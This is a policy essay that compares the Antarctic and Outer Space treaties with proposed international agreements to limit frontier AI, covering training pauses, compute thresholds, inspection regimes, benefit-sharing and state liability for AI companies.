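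The treaty's main consultative meetings are under strain too, as the deadlock over new members at Hiroshima showed. The parties did publish the minutes of that meeting less than a month later, possibly faster than ever before (Walters, 2026, *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*). The disputes, however, are about membership, fishing and conservation, and no party is openly trying to end the ban on military bases.

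### Nuclear weapons in space since 2024

The stakes have risen much further in space. Cotterell cites a European Space Agency estimate that about 15,800 working satellites now orbit the earth. Armies, banks and phone networks depend on them. A weapon that could disable thousands of satellites at once might appeal to a country that relies on them less than its enemies do.

In early 2024 the US government said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which unnamed officials described as nuclear-capable. That April the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said it wanted a ban on all weapons in space and denied that it planned to break the treaty.

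The allegation became more specific in November 2026. The US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (David, 2026). Three days later, German media reported that NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch such a satellite, called Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. German officials would not confirm the report, according to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026). The Russian embassy in Berlin called it propaganda. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, told Cole in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* that he didn't think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit.

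According to the German reports, Russia assembled Sputnik-S several years ago and is storing it near Moscow. If that is true, Russia has a finished weapon but has not yet broken the Outer Space Treaty, because it would violate the treaty only by putting the satellite in orbit. The treaty does not limit development, which seemed tolerable in 1967, so other governments would have a few weeks to persuade Russia not to launch it.

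The United States has also put weapons in orbit. *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed this in September 2026 without saying what the weapons were. If they are conventional, the Outer Space Treaty allows them. In December, Russia told the UN that it would stop reporting its military satellites. *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites* (Gohd, 2026) describes this as a violation of a 50-year-old agreement, which is separate from the Outer Space Treaty.

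The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has lasted 59 years without a known breach, but for most of that time nobody had a strong reason to break it. The ban still has some influence, since Russia answers the accusations against it by insisting that it "strictly adheres" to the treaty. Russia also has a self-interested reason to comply. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Cook that a nuclear explosion in orbit would probably destroy Russia's own satellites and those of its allies, including China. If Russia does not put a nuclear weapon in orbit, it will be hard to tell how much the treaty contributed to that decision.

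### Was the space treaty a success at all?

Some critics think people are too quick to call the Outer Space Treaty a success. They say that its vague rules on property discourage industry on the moon and asteroids, and that lawyers don't expect it to last. They accept that it probably helped to demilitarise space, but they aren't sure this made the world safer, because nuclear deterrence is complicated. Defenders reply that it is fairer to compare the treaty with having no agreement in 1967, and they blame later governments for not updating it.

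The defenders are right about the comparison, but the critics have a good answer on updating the treaty. Laws are usually harder to repeal than to pass, and the people who wrote the treaty could have predicted that. Advocates of early agreement rely on this difficulty when they hope that a rule will outlast the conditions that produced it. If they take credit for the treaty's durability, they must also accept blame when it goes out of date. Barentine and Venkatesan take a middle position that seems about right. They call the treaty a weak legal instrument with no real means of enforcement, and also "our best option to date".

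### Is it too late for AI?

AI in 2026 has far more military and commercial value than Antarctica had in 1959. Armed forces already use it in combat. In February 2024, for example, the US military used the Pentagon's Maven system to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Leading AI companies take in billions of dollars a year. The United States considers AI important enough that it restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China to slow Chinese progress in the technology.

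AI is also developing much faster than treaties usually do. Almost four years passed between the UN's declaration of principles for space in December 1963 and the Outer Space Treaty taking effect. In about the same time after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI went from a chatbot that made frequent mistakes to agents that can carry out long software projects. Negotiators starting today would have to write rules for systems they can't yet describe.

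It is therefore too late for an agreement like the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to cover AI as a whole. Governments and companies know that the technology is valuable, and they would be giving up something they already have.

Some uses of AI are still at the earlier stage. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the 1963 UN resolution on weapons in orbit, their agreement is not binding, has no means of verification, and rules out something that neither side seems to want. It limits one use of AI but not AI development. The history of space suggests that such a promise could become a treaty, and that it would be worth having if military planners later came under pressure to hand launch decisions to faster machines.

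The treaties offer little evidence that rival powers would accept limits on building much more capable AI, because neither treaty required the superpowers to stop developing something they were racing to build. Superintelligent AI does not exist yet, just as moon bases did not exist in 1967, but several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, and the American and Chinese governments both want to lead in AI. The two governments might still accept a limit if they were unsure who would win the race or feared losing control of the technology.

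## Could the rules on ownership, inspection, science and private companies work for AI?

The rule that would work best for AI is the Outer Space Treaty's requirement that governments take responsibility for what private companies do. The ownership rules would be the least useful because they deal with land, which, unlike AI systems, nobody can copy or manufacture. Any serious limit on AI would need inspections, but governments could accept them in Antarctica partly because polar stations held little worth hiding.

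### A freeze on claims and a pause in AI

The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on claims suspended a legal dispute over land that would still be there when the dispute resumed. The nearest AI counterpart in the literature is a pause or a cap on training, like the one Scher and colleagues propose. It would suspend an activity rather than a legal dispute, and whichever country was ahead at the start would keep its better models, its chips and its experienced engineers.

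*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause that stopped all progress would keep China in second place. A cap on compute alone might let Chinese companies catch up, since developers could still improve their algorithms and training data. Either way, one country would be at a disadvantage, whereas the Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims left every country's legal position unchanged.

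Under the Antarctic Treaty, a country cannot strengthen its territorial claim by building more stations while claims are frozen. In an AI pause, however, anything a country accumulated would give it an advantage once the pause ended. Scher and colleagues try to prevent a build-up by letting the agreement's governing council cap annual chip production and by banning research into better chips and training methods. These measures would do roughly what the Antarctic Treaty does in one sentence, but they would be much more burdensome.

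A pause also needs an ending. The freeze on claims didn't need one because nobody was waiting for a problem to be solved. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveyed eight cases and found that they mainly set out how a state may leave, and that none specified when the parties could declare the agreement's goal met.

For AI, the paper recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The conditions would be hard to write because companies that wanted to resume would try to satisfy the wording of any test rather than its purpose, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could deliberately cause AI incidents.

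A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, whereas leaving the Antarctic Treaty takes years. Four months is about as long as the fastest frontier data centres have taken to build. It is also shorter than the American lead over China, so if the United States gave notice, China would probably still be behind when the limits lapsed.

### Owning the moon and owning a model

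The Outer Space Treaty's non-appropriation rule covers places that nobody owned in 1967 and that only one country at a time could occupy. AI models are different because companies make and already own them, and one company's model does not stop another from training something similar.

The Outer Space Treaty treats manufactured objects differently from territory. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) notes that under Article VIII, sending an object into space does not change who owns it. An AI model is more like a satellite than like territory, so copying the space rules faithfully would leave AI companies owning the models they had built.

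A rule that no state may claim exclusive control of a superintelligent system could come closer to the treaties' rules on ownership, because it would at least apply to something nobody has yet. But the moon can remain unowned because it exists without anyone maintaining it, whereas a superintelligent system would have to run on somebody's computers. Whoever controlled those computers might well control the system.

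Chips are scarcer than AI models, which makes them more like land. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Because these companies already have owners and governments behind them, chipmaking is more like Antarctica, with its seven claimant countries, than like the unclaimed moon.

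Article I of the space treaty calls the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind". Haqq-Misra says lawyers generally read this as a right of access, which does not require a country to share its technology or revenue.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to go further by declaring the moon the "common heritage of mankind" and calling for an international system to share the gains from its resources. Haqq-Misra counts seventeen parties, none of which can launch its own spacecraft. He says most scholars consider the agreement a failure and gives its demand for redistribution as one reason.

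Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice. A promise that AI will benefit everyone would be easy to sign but would oblige nobody to pay. A duty to share profits would probably put off the United States and China, whose signatures matter most. Scher and colleagues propose a narrower benefit. Countries that joined could own and use AI chips under supervision, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. This resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than anything in the space treaties, and it seems more likely to work.

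### Why governments resist inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments seldom grant the free access that Antarctic observers have. A state that opens its bases to inspectors can prove that it is keeping an agreement, but it may also show a rival where it is weak. Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating without making the inspected state less safe, and sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

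Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model where one state might arm in secret and another tries to catch it. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a deal without inspections is possible only if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the benefit the deal can offer, which a cheater would lose, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

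As an invented example, suppose that λ is 10 percent, S is 10 and k is 1. If successful arming is worth 30, an 11 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If it is worth 80, the chance has to be 67 percent. Inspectors raise that chance, but they also learn things that would help their own side in a war. If they learn enough, their government may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

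Coe and Vaynman discuss the case of Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme. But he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the searches to protect himself, and American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

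In the early 1980s, during talks with the Soviet Union on medium-range nuclear missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", similar to the Antarctic rule. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets.

The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 by limiting inspectors' access. They relied partly on a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that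 left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### An Antarctic station and a data centre

Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests why inspection was easier in Antarctica. American observers visiting a Soviet polar station would have learned very little about how to fight the Soviet Union. A military base also takes a long time to build there, so even occasional visits had a fair chance of finding one.

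Antarctic inspections have been occasional. *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (Press and McGee, 2026) reports that they are expensive and depend on the weather, that inspectors usually give notice for safety reasons, and that some facilities have never been inspected. It also mentions critics who doubt that inspectors could recognise equipment with both civilian and military uses. No state has yet used the Outer Space Treaty's rule on visits.

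An inspector in a data centre could count the chips and measure the power supply, but this would not show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Finding out would require network measurements, records of the chips' activity, or the code itself. Closer inspection would also expose more customer data, trade secrets and perhaps military work.

Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft agreement shows how much access inspectors might need. Governments would have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips widely used for AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times that many. A training run above 10²² operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and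 the developer would have to disclose its code and data. Models that existed before the agreement could be trained further, but with no more than 10²³ operations.

A cluster at the registration size, 16 H100s, would need about two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at 8-bit precision and half their maximum speed. The cluster would then perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach the limit in about 63 million seconds. The other figures below use the same calculation and assume that a very large cluster runs as efficiently as a small one.

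| Cluster | 10²² (approval needed above this) | 10²³ (limit on further training of old models) | 10²⁴ (limit on new models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The registration rule therefore works fairly well against small secret clusters, although such a cluster could break the limit on old models in under three months. The rule would also become weaker if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 16 chips could reach in 81 days a level that would once have taken them two years.

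The bottom row of the table shows the bigger problem with copying the Antarctic rule. A large data centre could break the main limit in an afternoon, so an annual inspection would be almost useless. The draft instead requires continuous monitoring at registered sites, with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic.

The draft is weaker than the Antarctic Treaty on suspected secret sites, though. Inspecting one would require the consent of every member of the governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of its own territory. Each could still use spies and satellites. Scher and colleagues think these could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000.

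### Would the United States and China accept it?

Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that neither the United States nor China can accept an enforceable agreement at present. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to bind them through a treaty when it could regulate them itself. China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

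The draft would require the access that China is said to refuse. Developers would have to hand over copies of models from monitored training runs on request, and the agreement's technical body would have to share any information relevant to compliance with both Washington and Beijing. Larger training runs would be illegal, so these models would be fairly small and the secrets at risk would be less valuable than a frontier developer's are today. But inspectors would also work in buildings where companies ran their existing frontier models.

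Narrower checks could help, as the factory sensor did in 1987. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model, so inspectors could confirm that the cables were too slow for training without reading any code. Wasil and colleagues mention hardware that would automatically alert an international authority if it detected unauthorised code. Scher and colleagues would also allow inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres.

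Inspections have sometimes gone ahead despite fears of industrial espionage. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), governments worried that IAEA inspectors would steal commercial secrets, and Japan pushed for especially strict confidentiality rules. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership transitions and social unrest can also make arms control possible, and that states that once expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

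*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that imperfect checks would be enough for an agreement on superintelligence, though it accepts that a treaty on AI in general is unlikely to work. It relies on two tests from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023): how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is built into a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general does badly on both. A superintelligence project would do better, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and no economy depends on superintelligence yet.

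*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that governments would have little reason to cheat, since the winner of a race might lose control of the system or provoke a war. In its illustrative example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

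This depends heavily on both governments believing that superintelligence is dangerous to its owner. A government that felt sure it could control the system might value racing alone at 50 instead of 2. It would then want to cheat even if it fully trusted its rival, and only a high risk of being caught would stop it. Neither government can easily know which view the other holds, so designing an agreement around weak checks would be unwise.

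### Who should do the inspecting?

Antarctic inspectors are nationals of the states that send them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that in treaties between two countries, the parties also inspect each other about 95 percent of the time. In treaties with many parties, an international organisation supplies the inspectors in about 47 percent of cases. Such organisations also use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as the parties do.

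Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international inspectorate for AI. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send people to a site when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another. This would remove the veto that Scher and colleagues' draft gives the United States and China, but both countries would have to give it up in advance.

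A neutral inspectorate could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But governments would have to trust it not to leak, and the CIA's use of the Iraq inspections gives them reason for doubt. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

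### What rivals can safely share

Scientific exchange worked in Antarctica because measurements of ice and weather revealed little of military value. The obvious counterpart in AI is joint safety research, which can reveal much more. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon also shows what the model can do. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful as a weapon.

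Governments have shared parts of other sensitive technologies. The United States led the creation of INTELSAT, a consortium founded in 1964 to build a worldwide network of communications satellites. Its engineers taught other members how to build ground stations, but the consortium kept control of launches, since rockets that carry satellites can be adapted to carry warheads. A country could do something similar with AI by letting other countries use a model over the internet while keeping its weights at home. But INTELSAT is poor evidence of whether rivals would share technology this way, because its founding members were mostly American allies and the Soviet bloc set up its own network.

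The scientific exchanges on nuclear security that began in 1994 are more relevant. American scientists worked with Chinese scientists until 1999, and with Russian scientists until 2005, on storing nuclear material safely and protecting it from theft. They agreed on security rules beforehand and discussed procedures and general techniques, not weapon designs. The work with China ended after a congressional report accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets, so even careful cooperation can become politically damaging.

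Openness can create trust, as it did with encryption. In 1997 the US government invited cryptographers from around the world to propose a new encryption standard and look for flaws in each other's designs. The winning design, by two Belgians, now protects much of the world's banking. Openness matters because governments do interfere. The US National Security Agency, for example, promoted a random-number generator that became part of an international standard, and cryptographers suspected it contained a back door.

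The best subjects for cooperation on AI are therefore probably protecting model weights from theft, stopping criminals from misusing widely available models, and developing tools to verify an agreement. Both governments would gain from this work, and researchers would not need to give access to their newest models.

### Making governments answer for AI companies

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to supervise their space companies. Governments can do this because a company needs a rocket and a launch site, and other countries can see the launch. They also have a financial reason to be careful, because under Article VII a state may have to pay for damage that objects launched from its territory cause to other countries.

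Scher and colleagues' draft has a close counterpart, which would require each government to stop every company and person in its jurisdiction from breaking the training limits, and to have a domestic agency enforce the research ban. Companies could keep their large data centres under supervision. American regulators already supervise private companies this way in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat plants cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

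The draft handles companies that work across borders better than the space treaty does. Haqq-Misra notes that when a company registers in one country and launches from another, the two governments could disagree about which is responsible for an accident. In AI, a company in one country might employ someone in a second who operates chips in a third. The draft's research ban would require each of the three governments to stop the part of the research in its own jurisdiction.

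Supervision would still be harder than in space. Chatham House says that regulators lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to examine companies' models independently. It cites a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. A government can therefore promise other countries that it will control its AI companies without being able to check whether it is doing so.

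The "continuing supervision" that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires also becomes impossible once a company publishes a model's weights. Other countries can track a satellite for as long as it stays in orbit, but anyone can copy published weights, and neither the company nor its government can recall them. An AI version of Article VI would therefore have to rely mainly on authorisation before training and before release.

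Article VII would be harder to adapt. An AI version might, for example, require governments to pay for harm their companies' models do abroad. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, everyone knew whose it was, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that after an AI incident, it may be unclear whether the system, its user, its owner or its maker is at fault. Drafters could start with cases where the cause is easier to establish, such as when a company trained a model illegally or released one without its government's approval.
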